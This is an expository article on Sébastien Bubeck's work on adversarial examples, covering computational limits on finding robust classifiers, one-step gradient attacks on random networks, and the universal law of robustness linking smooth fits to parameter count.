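# Sébastien Bubeck's theory of adversarial robustness: computational limits and the universal law of robustness

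## What are adversarial examples, and what did Bubeck and his co-authors ask about them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too little for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives it a different label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the effect in neural networks in 2013, and many papers followed on attacks (methods for finding such changes) and defences (methods for making models withstand them).

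By 2018, defences against adversarial examples were still weak. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the best classifiers labelled more than 95% of unaltered images correctly. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn noted in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) that even with the strongest known defence, accuracy was below 50% when an attacker could change each pixel value by about 0.01.

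Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician and computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, wanted to know why every known learning method failed in this way. In the 2018 paper, he and his co-authors set out four possible explanations: no robust classifier exists; one exists, but identifying it takes too much training data; there is enough data, but finding the classifier takes too much computation; or researchers had not yet found the right algorithm. Two years later, Bubeck and other co-authors asked whether a model has to be larger to be robust.

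### The basic terms

A toy classifier shows how small changes to an image can flip the answer. Suppose each image has 10,000 pixels, each with the value +1 or −1. The classifier multiplies every pixel by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and answers "cat" when the total is positive. If the total for a picture of a cat is 1, an attacker can move every pixel by 0.02 against the sign of its weight. This lowers the total by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2, to −1, and the answer flips. Each pixel changes by only 2% of its value, but all 10,000 changes push the total in the same direction.

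The theory usually measures the size of a change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the coordinates. The image above has length 100 and the attacker's change has length 2.

A classifier is robust if its answer stays correct under every change to the input up to a stated size, usually written ε. Accuracy on unaltered inputs does not guarantee this. Suppose each input is a single number, with class A at −3 and class B at +3. Boundaries at 0 and at 2.9 both classify every unaltered input correctly. The boundary at 0 tolerates any change smaller than 3, but with the boundary at 2.9, a change of 0.2 is enough to push a class B input to the wrong side.

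In practice the definition has to allow for some failures. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) compare an ordinary task with a robust one. The ordinary task is to find a region of input space that contains at least 99% of the inputs from one class and excludes at least 99% of those from the other. The robust task requires the whole ball of radius ε around an input to fall on the correct side, for at least 99% of the inputs from each class.

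The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, or formally the supremum of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of different inputs x and x′. A small L means a smooth function. Many classifiers compute a number f(x) and use its sign as the answer, and a small L protects that answer from small changes to the input. If f(x) = 1 and L = 2, a change of length r moves the output by at most 2r, so no change shorter than 1/2 can flip the sign. In general, the prediction is safe against every change shorter than |f(x)|/L, so with L = 200 the protected distance in this example shrinks to 1/200. A large L does not necessarily make a prediction fragile, because L is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, and the function may still be flat around a particular input.

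Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including any random noise in it. If an annotator has mislabelled one photograph in a thousand, an interpolating model reproduces those mistakes. Interpolation can conflict with smoothness. If two inputs at distance 0.01 have the labels +1 and −1, any interpolating function must change by 2 over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 200. Random inputs in high dimension usually lie much further apart, and a smooth function through all the labels then exists. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) therefore asked how much larger a network has to be to fit the data smoothly than to fit them at all.

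The usual baseline for that comparison comes from counting equations. A straight line has two adjustable parameters and can pass through two points, while fitting three points generally requires a third parameter, as in a parabola. Similarly, fitting n training labels takes about n parameters, and using many more is called overparameterization. The handwritten-digit collection MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a network with three million parameters has 50 for every image. Such networks are normal in deep learning, and Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, set out to explain the gap between practice and the classical count.

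### One gradient step in a random network

How easily an attack can succeed is clearest in a model simple enough for exact analysis. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the function

f(x) = (1/√k) · [a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)],

a network with one hidden layer of k neurons. Each weight vector w consists of d independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, so its length is about 1. Each coefficient a is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The activation ψ is a fixed non-linear function, for example the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. The network is untrained: its weights are random and no data have shaped them. It therefore has no correct answers to lose, and an adversarial example here is an input that flips the sign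 of f after a change much shorter than the input itself.

The input x has length √d, so each product w·x is a Gaussian number of typical size 1. The network adds up k terms of about that size with random signs, which gives a sum of size about √k, and then divides by √k. The output therefore has size about 1, however many inputs or neurons the network has. A similar calculation shows that the gradient also has length about 1. The gradient is the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length is the slope in that direction.

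The output and its gradient both have size about 1, so a step of length about 1 straight downhill should bring the output to zero, and a slightly longer step should flip its sign. This works only if the slope stays roughly constant along the way. For smooth activations it does, because the matrix of second derivatives has size about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. A step of length 1 can therefore change the gradient by only about 1/√d, so the function is nearly linear over that distance.

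For d = 10,000, the input has length 100 and the step has length about 1, so the change is about 1% of the input's length, up to constants. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − γ, and the step length that suffices grows only with √log(1/γ), so reducing γ from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 doubles the step.

ReLU needs a separate proof because it has a kink at zero, where it has no second derivative. Bubeck and colleagues instead bounded the chance that a neuron switches on or off during the step. For a fixed step of length 1 in dimension 10,000, that chance is at most about 4%, so most of the gradient stays the same. They then extended the argument to all steps of that length at once, which the proof requires because the gradient depends on the weights.

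The two theorems cover different widths:

| Activation | Widths k for which one gradient step provably works |
|---|---|
| Smooth: not constant, with bounded slope and a slope that itself changes at a bounded rate | From a constant, which depends on the permitted failure rate, up to any size subexponential in d |
| ReLU | From about d·log²d up to about exp(d^0.24) |

The ReLU range applies only when d is very large. With the unspecified constants set to 1 and a failure rate of 10%, no width meets both conditions at d = 10,000, because the lower limit is about 850,000 neurons and the upper limit is only about a hundred. Bubeck and colleagues remark that a modified proof raises the exponent from 0.24 to anything below 1/2, which would relax the upper limit considerably. The experiments are still better evidence about ReLU networks of ordinary size.

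In these experiments, the researchers drew 100 random networks for each setting and 100 random inputs per network, then searched for the smallest multiple of the gradient, up to 20, that flipped the sign of the network's output. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, the sign flipped for all 10,000 inputs in each setting. That result alone would prove little at the smallest of these sizes, where an input has length about 7 and a step of 20 gradients can be longer than the input. It is more telling that the smallest successful multiple stayed roughly constant as d and k grew, while the inputs became longer. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, although the deeper ones needed larger d and k before the sign flipped for every input.

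In 2020, Amit Daniely and Hadas Schacham proved that gradient descent with many steps finds adversarial examples in random ReLU networks far narrower than the input dimension d, and conjectured that the networks need not be narrow. The 2021 result confirmed most of that conjecture for two-layer networks and showed that a single step is enough. It did not settle the case of ReLU networks with widths close to d, or of networks with widths exponential in d. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) later proved that gradient steps also succeed in multi-layer random networks. Geometric arguments about high-dimensional space can explain why adversarial examples lie close to most inputs, but not why such a simple search finds them.

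Near-linearity explains this vulnerability, at least here. Soon after the original discovery, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, and they used that idea to build a successful one-step attack. The toy classifier above is the extreme case of such behavior. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues also point out that a single direction (the sum of all the weight vectors, each multiplied by its sign a) could replace the gradient in the proof, so the same direction works for different inputs.

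The theorem cannot hold for every trained network, because adversarial training, in which developers train a network on adversarial examples, can make it fairly resistant to one-step attacks. Aleksander Madry and colleagues found that networks trained against one-step attacks still failed against multi-step attacks, and that training on multi-step attacks gave better protection. In 2021 there was still no theoretical explanation for this.

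The example also shows that a Lipschitz constant means little without the scale of the inputs. The random network's inputs have length √d, and its slope at a typical input is only about 1. If we shrink the inputs to length 1 and adjust the network to give the same outputs, the slope becomes about √d, or 100 for d = 10,000. The work on network size uses inputs of length about 1 and calls a fit smooth if its Lipschitz constant stays bounded as d grows. A prediction of size 1 then withstands changes that are a fixed fraction of the input's length.

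### The sequence of work

Bubeck joined Microsoft Research in 2014, after three years as an assistant professor at Princeton, and went on to lead its Machine Learning Foundations group, according to a profile by Microsoft Research. He did his work on adversarial examples there. In the first paper, in May 2018, he, Eric Price of the University of Texas at Austin and Ilya Razenshteyn of Microsoft Research argued that a robust classifier can exist and still be too hard to compute. In November 2018 the three of them and Yin Tat Lee, of the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, rebuilt the argument on a standard assumption from cryptography. In November 2020 Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li of Carnegie Mellon University and Dheeraj Nagaraj of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology conjectured that a two-layer network needs many more neurons to fit data smoothly than to fit them at all. Li and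 Nagaraj did part of that work while visiting Microsoft Research. Bubeck wrote the single-gradient-step paper of 2021 with Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri of the University of California, Berkeley, Gauthier Gidel of the Université de Montréal and its affiliated institute Mila, and Rémi Tachet des Combes of Microsoft Research.

Also in 2021, Bubeck and Mark Sellke, then a doctoral student at Stanford, proved that for a broad class of models and data, a smooth fit takes about d times as many parameters as a fit that need not be smooth. They called this the "universal law of robustness". NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, gave the paper one of its six Outstanding Paper Awards that year. The committee started from 62 candidates, according to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues' *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Award Recipients* (2021). The journal version, Bubeck and Sellke (2023), appeared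 in the *Journal of the ACM*. Bubeck now works at OpenAI, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). Sellke is an assistant professor at Harvard and has also worked on an OpenAI research team, according to the Harvard Department of Statistics' *Mark Sellke is Featured in Wall Street Journal and Nature* (2026).

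## Can a robust classifier exist and still be too hard to find?

The four explanations in the May 2018 paper call for different responses. If no robust classifier exists, every defence will fail. If training sets are too small, developers can collect more data, but that will not help if the obstacle is computation. If researchers have missed the right algorithm, they should keep looking. Bubeck and colleagues argued against the data explanation and for the computational one.

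Bubeck and colleagues also doubted that robust classifiers are impossible, because people recognize objects in photographs robustly, though not perfectly. The theoretical case for impossibility came from Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues, who modelled an image as the output of a function g applied to many Gaussian random numbers. In high dimension, a small change to those numbers can move most inputs across any classifier's boundary. If g is smooth, the image also changes only a little, but Bubeck and colleagues suspected that a g capable of producing real photographs would not be smooth enough.

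### How much data robust learning needs

Suppose a finite list of classifiers includes one that makes no mistakes, even on altered inputs. A learner can test the whole list on n training examples and keep any classifier that labels every example correctly under every permitted change. A classifier that fails on at least 1% of inputs passes this test with probability at most 0.99ⁿ. With 2^1000 classifiers on the list, about 70,000 examples make it very unlikely that any such classifier passes, and doubling the length of the list adds about 70 more. The number of examples needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers. Bubeck and colleagues also proved this for lists on which even the best classifier makes some mistakes.

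The learner would still have to run 2^1000 tests, so the theorem shows only that the data contain enough information. The theorem also extends to infinite families if a finite list approximates them well. For example, if a neural network with W weights and ℓ layers can approximately generate the inputs of each class, the required number of examples grows roughly in proportion to W·ℓ.

Learning a robust classifier can still take more data than learning an ordinary one. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues studied two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, so far apart that one example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier, and showed that a robust one takes at least about √d examples. The theorem of Bubeck and colleagues shows that about d examples are enough for that task.

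*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) supports the case against the data explanation with a sharper result. It proves that, for classes of classifiers with a given VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way), robust learning needs the same number of examples in the worst case as ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, whatever changes the attacker may make. This is compatible with Schmidt's example, because individual tasks can still be much easier than the worst case when there is no attacker. The learner in the proof draws random subsets of the data, finds the classifier with the fewest robust errors on each subset, and takes a majority vote. The proof assumes a procedure for finding those classifiers and puts no limit on how long it runs.

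These bounds require some restriction on the classifiers. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, describe inputs drawn from exponentially many points that all lie far apart. Every labelling of the points is robust, so the labels already seen give no information about the others, and learning can take exponentially many examples.

### A classifier hidden in a subspace

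To support the computational explanation, Bubeck and colleagues needed a task with a robust classifier that no efficient algorithm can learn. Nobody knows how to prove this for all algorithms without assumptions, so they proved it for statistical query (SQ) algorithms. An SQ algorithm submits a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives its average over each class to within τ, but never sees individual examples. Estimating an average to within τ = 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples. Michael Kearns introduced the model, which covers most standard methods, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent.

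The construction starts with two distributions on a line whose low moments (the averages of t, t², t³ and so on) match those of a standard Gaussian. In a small example, distribution A takes the values −1 and +1 with probability 1/2 each. Distribution B takes the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values −√3 and +√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like the Gaussian, yet they have no value in common. Their moments first differ at the fourth, which is 1 for A and 3 for B.

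To match at least the first m moments, Bubeck and colleagues placed A on the m zeros of a Hermite polynomial and B on the m + 1 zeros of the next one. Each point of A is then at least about 1/√m from every point of B. They also shrank both distributions slightly and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/m. The noise is narrower than the gaps, so A and B still rarely overlap.

Bubeck and colleagues hid these distributions in d-dimensional space by choosing k perpendicular directions that the learner does not know. Along those directions, the coordinates of a class A input are independent draws from distribution A, and those of a class B input are independent draws from distribution B. In all other directions, both classes are Gaussian noise. Anyone who knows the k directions can classify inputs quickly and robustly by checking which set of points most of the k coordinates are close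 to. To defeat this rule, an attacker has to shift a large share of those coordinates by about 1/√m each, a total change of length about √(k/m). The construction needs many hidden directions because with only one, the robust radius would shrink as m grows.

A learner that doesn't know the directions has to consider exponentially many candidate subspaces, all nearly perpendicular to one another. With any one query, it can distinguish the data from pure Gaussian noise for only a tiny fraction of these subspaces. For the rest, the Gaussian average is an acceptable answer for both classes, so the query gives the learner no information. An SQ algorithm therefore needs exponentially many queries to do noticeably better than guessing, even if the error τ is exponentially small.

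So far the task is hard even when no one alters the inputs. The last step makes it easy without an attacker by adding to each input a coordinate that is 0 for class A and a small positive number ρ for class B. A linear rule with its threshold at ρ/2 then classifies every unaltered input correctly, and logistic regression can learn such a rule. But an attacker who can change an input by more than ρ can give this coordinate the same value in both classes, so the learner again has to find the hidden subspace.

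The robust classifier tolerates changes up to a certain length, its radius, which can be any constant fixed in advance. With a somewhat weaker bound on query precision, the radius can grow almost as fast as √log d, while typical inputs have length about √d. For d = 10,000 and with unspecified constants set to 1, the radius is at most about 3 and the inputs have length 100. About d examples contain enough information to find this classifier, but SQ algorithms cannot efficiently learn even a far less robust one, with a radius just above ρ.

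### Random strings and the factors of N

In the November 2018 paper with Yin Tat Lee, Bubeck replaced the hidden subspace with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. The classifier's task is to tell the two kinds of string apart.

A counting argument shows that a robust classifier exists. Suppose the generator turns 500-bit seeds into 1,000-bit strings. It has at most 2^500 outputs among the 2^1000 possible strings, and almost every random string differs from all of them in at least 100 positions, which puts it at a Euclidean distance of at least √100 = 10 from each. A classifier that answers "generated" for everything within distance 5 of an output, and "random" otherwise, therefore withstands every change shorter than 5. For comparison, a typical 1,000-bit string has a Euclidean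 length of about 22. In general, both the radius and the Euclidean length of the input are of order √n for strings of n bits, so no classifier could tolerate changes of a larger order.

This classifier is fully defined, but no efficient algorithm can evaluate it, because such an algorithm would break the generator. Bubeck and colleagues noted that their original list had missed the case where a robust classifier exists but none can be evaluated efficiently, and they added it as a fifth possibility.

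For the computational explanation, they needed a classifier that is easy to evaluate but hard to find, so they turned to the Blum–Blum–Shub generator. Its secret key, or trapdoor, is a pair of large primes whose product N can be public. The generator turns its seed into a square modulo N, which is the remainder left when a square number is divided by N. It then repeatedly takes a square root modulo N, always choosing the root that is itself a square, and outputs 1 if the root is odd and 0 if it is even. With N = 7 × 11 = 77 and a starting value of 4, the successive roots are 9, 25 and 16 (9² = 81, for example, leaves the remainder 4), so the output is 1, 1, 0.

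Each generated input consists of the seed followed by the output. Anyone who knows the factors of N can rerun the generator from the seed and compare the result with the output. Without the factors, no efficient algorithm can tell generated strings from random ones if the quadratic residuosity assumption holds. This standard cryptographic assumption is, roughly, that no efficient algorithm can recognize squares modulo N without knowing N's factors. As before, an extra coordinate reveals the label, which makes ordinary classification easy.

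The new version covers every polynomial-time algorithm, not just the one family of methods that the SQ bound covers, but it depends on an unproved assumption. It also raises the radius from about √log n to about √n.

However, the claim about the radius had a gap. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, observed that the factors of N help to recognize an intact string but not to repair an altered one. The obvious remedy is to try every set of bits the attacker might have flipped, but for ten flips in a string of 1,000 bits, that means about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. The classifier is therefore efficient only against a constant number of flipped bits, and whether a better one exists seems to depend on open questions in number theory.

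Degwekar and colleagues closed the gap with error-correcting codes, which add enough redundancy to a message for a decoder to recover it after damage. Their task uses a pseudorandom function F, whose values look random to anyone without its secret key. Each input encodes x together with the single bit F(x) in one class, or the opposite bit in the other. An extra bit at the front reveals the label. A classifier with the key can decode the input and check the encoded bit against F(x), even after an attacker has flipped one eighth of all the bits. If the attacker erases the front bit, a learner without the key has to predict F on new inputs, which F is designed to make infeasible. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography needs at least this assumption, so the computational explanation is possible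 in principle under about as weak an assumption as cryptography offers.

They also confirmed the fifth possibility without any cryptographic assumption. Suppose no efficient algorithm can compute a function g much better than by guessing. Then encoded pairs (x, g(x)) give a task that has a robust classifier but no efficient robust classifier.

### Algorithms outside the statistical query model

The SQ bound for the hidden-subspace task applies only to SQ algorithms, so a fast algorithm of another kind could still exist. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues thought this unlikely and wrote that a fast algorithm for their task would be "a remarkable breakthrough in SQ theory". The only problems then known to be exponentially hard for SQ algorithms but quickly solvable by other methods involved linear equations over finite fields.

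Three years later, *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) and *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) gave fast algorithms for closely related problems. In both, the task is to find a single hidden direction in otherwise Gaussian data. In the simplest case, each input's coordinate along that direction is an integer. Any d + 1 inputs in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, and their unknown integer coordinates satisfy the same relation. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which finds short vectors in a regular grid of points, can recover the integers from this relation. Solving linear equations then gives the hidden direction.

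Diakonikolas and Kane extended the method to any distribution on a small number of known points. It would cover distributions A and B above, planted in one direction, if they had no noise. But the method works only if the noise is exponentially small. At d = 10,000, with constants set to 1, the deviations would have to stay below roughly 2^−10,000. In the 2018 construction by Bubeck and colleagues, the noise has standard deviation 1/m, where m is a small power of d. Even at m = 100, this is 0.01, which is far too large, so the known lattice algorithms do not solve the task.

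The SQ bound also depends on the noise, because its proof requires the ratio between the planted density and the Gaussian density to stay bounded. Zadik and colleagues therefore say that their algorithm does not contradict the known SQ bounds. They add that a noisy version of one of the problems they solve is hard under a standard assumption from lattice cryptography.

Noise does not guarantee hardness. According to the low-degree conjecture, if low-degree polynomials cannot detect a hidden structure in a sufficiently symmetric and noisy problem, no efficient algorithm can. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version that also covered somewhat slower algorithms. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) presented a noisy problem that has a polynomial-time algorithm even though the low-degree method suggests exponential hardness. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree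 Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) then refuted the standard polynomial-time version. These counterexamples concern other problems, but they weaken the inference that if a restricted class of algorithms fails, all efficient ones do. The cryptographic tasks do not rely on that inference and are now the stronger evidence.

### Could natural tasks be hard in this way?

All these tasks are artificial. Their designers put the label in one fragile coordinate and made the robust information computationally hard to extract. Bubeck and colleagues said the most important open question for their thesis is whether it holds for natural distributions, and noted that there is no agreed definition of a natural distribution of images.

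Degwekar and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that image recognition is hard in this way. They proved that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, the task yields a one-way function. The proof uses the attacker's altered inputs from each of the two classes. A robust classifier can tell the two collections apart, so their distributions are very different, yet no efficient learner can distinguish them. By a known theorem, any such pair of distributions yields a one-way function. Under some further natural conditions, the task also yields a weak form of public-key encryption. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if photographs of everyday objects gave rise to cryptography, and they suggest that for natural tasks the right algorithm has not been found yet.

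This is an argument from plausibility. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, so the theorem does not rule out hard natural tasks. The theorem also uses a strict definition of hardness, in which a single efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner, so it does not cover tasks where each learner fails against a different attacker.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, narrowed that possibility for a broader kind of attack, in which inputs must look natural to the defender but need not be small changes to existing inputs. The defender may flag suspicious inputs. They proved that for every classification task learnable with modest resources, either one attack with computing budget S fools every defender with a budget well below √S, or one defence with budget S withstands every attacker with a budget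 well below √S, or both. Nobody knows which alternative applies to images.

Computational limits can also help the defender by restricting the attacker, as they do in the learning problems constructed in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019). Those problems are modified versions of natural ones, and the paper leaves open whether the defender can gain the same advantage in image classification itself.

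The most direct evidence against a general computational barrier is an algorithm that Lange and colleagues published in November 2026 for inputs with a standard Gaussian distribution. They call K the boundary ratio of a classifier if, for every distance r, at most a fraction Kr of inputs lie within r of its decision boundary. Their algorithm finds a classifier that is nearly as accurate as the best one with boundary ratio K and has only a constant factor more inputs near its boundary. For fixed K and accuracy, the running time is polynomial in d. If r is small enough, the running time nearly matches the SQ lower bound for learning the same class without requiring robustness.

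Earlier methods fitted a polynomial to the labels and classified by its sign, which can be accurate but fragile. Requiring the polynomial to vary little within distance r of a typical input would address this, but checking that requirement can be computationally intractable. Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with an extra variable a, and require Q to rise at least as fast in a as it changes in any direction of x. The predictor's outputs within distance r of x then all lie between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r), and standard optimization methods can handle the requirement. According to the paper, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the extra variable. The full proof relaxes the requirement slightly and allows a small set of exceptional inputs.

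For Gaussian inputs, the result also addresses the fifth possibility, because every classifier with a modest boundary ratio has a robust approximation that is easy to compute. The result does not apply to the hidden-subspace task because its inputs cluster away from the boundary, whereas many Gaussian inputs would fall into the gaps between the clusters. Real images are not Gaussian either, and Lange and colleagues describe robustness for modern large-scale systems as still far from reach.

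## Why does a smooth fit need so many more parameters?

In the computational explanation, robust classifiers exist but are hard to find. Bubeck's later work is about how a model may have too few parameters to fit its training data smoothly, a limit that even unlimited computing power would not remove. He and his colleagues came across this limit in 2019 while trying to prove theorems about robustness. "We were studying adversarial examples — and then scale imposed itself on us," he recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* (2022).

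### The 2020 conjecture

Bubeck and colleagues considered n random points on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions and gave each point a random label, +1 or −1. Such labels follow no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorizing them. The conjecture is that, with high probability, every two-layer network with k neurons that fits all n labels satisfies

L ≥ c·√(n/k),

where c is a positive constant.

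If smoothness does not matter, about n/d neurons are enough to fit the labels. Each neuron has d input weights, so a network of that size has about n parameters, which matches the classical count of one parameter per equation. According to the conjecture, its Lipschitz constant L is at least of order √d. The bound falls to a constant only when the number of neurons k reaches about n, which makes the network d times larger. For n = 10,000 and d = 100, about 100 neurons can fit the data with L around 10 or more, while a fit with L near 1 takes about 10,000 neurons (both up to constants).

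A smooth network with n neurons is easy to build. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly perpendicular to one another, so small caps around them do not overlap. The neuron 10·ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9) equals 1 at the training point xᵢ and 0 outside a cap around it. If we multiply each neuron by its point's label and add them, the sum fits every label with L at most 10. The conjecture implies that this crude design, with one neuron for each training example, is essentially the smallest two-layer network that achieves a constant L.

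Smaller networks have to share neurons between examples. Bubeck and colleagues showed how one neuron can fit n/k examples with the same label, but the Lipschitz constant of their network grows like n/k, up to a logarithm. With 100 examples per neuron, the constant is of order 100, while the conjectured optimum, √(n/k), is of order 10. Shmalo (2026) writes in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that it is still open whether two-layer networks can reach this optimum across the whole range.

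In 2020, Bubeck and colleagues proved the lower bound only in special cases, such as when n is close to d. They also proved it with L replaced by a quantity computed from the network's weights. This is weaker than the conjecture, because L is never larger than that quantity and could be much smaller. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) then settled the case of bounded weights, and Shmalo has since removed that restriction for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, though the resulting bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

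### What the experiments measured

Bubeck and colleagues also trained two-layer ReLU networks on random Gaussian inputs with random labels. They used Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, and batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. They kept only the networks that had memorized their labels. The exact Lipschitz constant of a network is hard to compute, so they instead recorded the length of the largest gradient at 1,000 new random points.

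One experiment trained 906 networks with n ranging from 100 to 2,000 and with varying d and k. The largest gradient rose roughly in proportion to √(n/k). A second experiment fixed n at 10,000 and varied d from 10 to 5,000. With k = n, the largest gradient stayed roughly constant. With k = 10n/d (1,000 neurons at d = 100 and 20 at d = 5,000), it grew roughly in proportion to √d.

Both results fit the conjecture but are limited evidence for it. The conjecture covers every network that fits the data, including networks smoother than those Adam finds. The steepest part of a network may also lie far from all 1,000 test points, so the largest gradient measured at those points can underestimate L.

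In a smaller test by Shmalo, however, L did not fall at the conjectured rate. Shmalo trained networks on 192 points in 24 dimensions, with a penalty that favoured smooth solutions. As the width rose from 24 to 96 to 384 neurons, the estimated L fell from 5.5 to 4.9 to 4.8, while √(n/k) fell from 2.8 to 0.7. The estimates stayed above the conjectured minimum. Shmalo notes that the training did not reach the true minimum, so smoother fits may exist.

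### The universal law

Bubeck and Sellke extended the bound from two-layer networks to almost any kind of model by counting parameters where the conjecture counts neurons. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, with labels between −1 and 1.
- The labels contain noise. The noise level σ², the average variance of the label once the input is known, is greater than zero.
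- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do.
- The model has p adjustable parameters, whose size is at most polynomial in n and d, and its output changes at a bounded rate when the parameters change.

Under these conditions, with high probability, every model in the class whose average squared training error is at most σ² − ε satisfies

L ≥ (ε/σ)·√(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithms. Here ε is the margin by which the training error falls below the noise level, not the size of an attacker's change. A two-layer network with k neurons has about kd parameters, so √(nd/p) becomes √(n/k), as in the conjecture.

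By the theorem, a smooth fit needs about nd parameters. Peter (2026) proves in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* that fitting below the noise level by ε takes nε² parameters, up to constants and logarithms, even if the fit need not be smooth. For a fixed ε, requiring smoothness therefore multiplies the number of parameters needed by about d.

Isoperimetry is the condition that brings in the dimension. A distribution satisfies it with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

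P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where E f is the average value of f. In high dimension, a smooth function is thus nearly constant on almost all inputs. For example, the first coordinate of x is a function with L = 1. On the unit sphere in 10,000 dimensions it could be anything from −1 to 1, but its typical size is only 0.01.

The standard examples are the uniform distribution on the unit sphere and the Gaussian distribution with variance 1/d in each coordinate. For the Gaussian, c = 1, so with d = 10,000 and L = 1, the chance that f differs from its average by 0.05 or more is below 1 in 100,000. With d = 100, the formula gives a bound above 1 for the same deviation, which doesn't restrict the probability at all.

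Data with well-separated classes can violate isoperimetry. If photographs of cats and cars form two distant clusters, a smooth function can equal −1 on one cluster and +1 on the other, far from its overall average on every input. The theorem therefore also allows mixtures in which each cluster satisfies isoperimetry separately. Peter shows that a weaker form of concentration can be enough. For data on a curved surface inside the input space, d can be the surface's dimension, as von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) note in *The Price of Robustness*, and this matters for estimates about real image collections.

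The noise condition is needed because noiseless labels may follow a smooth, simple rule. If every label equals the first coordinate of its input, a linear function fits all the data with L = 1, however large n is, so no lower bound of this kind can hold. Noise prevents such a simple fit. Suppose the correct label is +1 or −1 and annotators flip it 10% of the time. The label at a given input then averages 0.8 or −0.8, with variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. No rule based on the input alone can have an expected squared error below 0.36, so a model whose training error is clearly lower must have memorized some of the annotators' mistakes.

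### The proof in four steps

The proof starts by turning a good fit into a correlation with the noise. Write each label as yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + zᵢ, where g(xᵢ) is the average label for that input and zᵢ is the noise. The squared error of a model f on one example is then

(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² = (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² − 2zᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) + zᵢ².

Averaged over the training set, the last term is close to σ², and the first term on the right cannot be negative. The total can therefore be as low as σ² − ε only if zᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) averages at least about ε/2. Because g does not depend on the noise zᵢ, zᵢg(xᵢ) averages nearly zero, so zᵢf(xᵢ) must average at least about ε/2.

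This is extremely unlikely for any one smooth function chosen before the data. By isoperimetry, f(xᵢ) is a constant plus a fluctuation of size about L/√d. The constant contributes almost nothing, because the noise averages out. The product of the fluctuation and the noise has mean zero, so its average over n examples is typically about L/√(nd) in size. The chance that it reaches ε/2 is exponentially small in ε²nd/L².

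Suppose n = 100,000, d = 100, L = 1 and the labels are purely random, so that a perfect fit has ε = 1. The average product has a typical size of about 0.0003 and must reach 0.5, which is roughly 1,600 standard deviations. The chance of this is around e^(−1,250,000). If we knew only that f lies between −1 and 1, the typical size would be 0.003, and the chance would be around e^(−12,500). Isoperimetry therefore makes the exponent larger by a factor of d, which is 100 here.

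However, training chooses the function after seeing the data, so the bound has to cover all candidates at once. For a class of N functions, the chance that at least one fits the data is at most N times the chance for a single function. In the example, a class with far fewer than e^(1,250,000) functions of this smoothness almost certainly contains none that fits. In general, a fit requires log N to be at least of order ε²nd/L², which means L must be at least of order ε·√(nd/log N).

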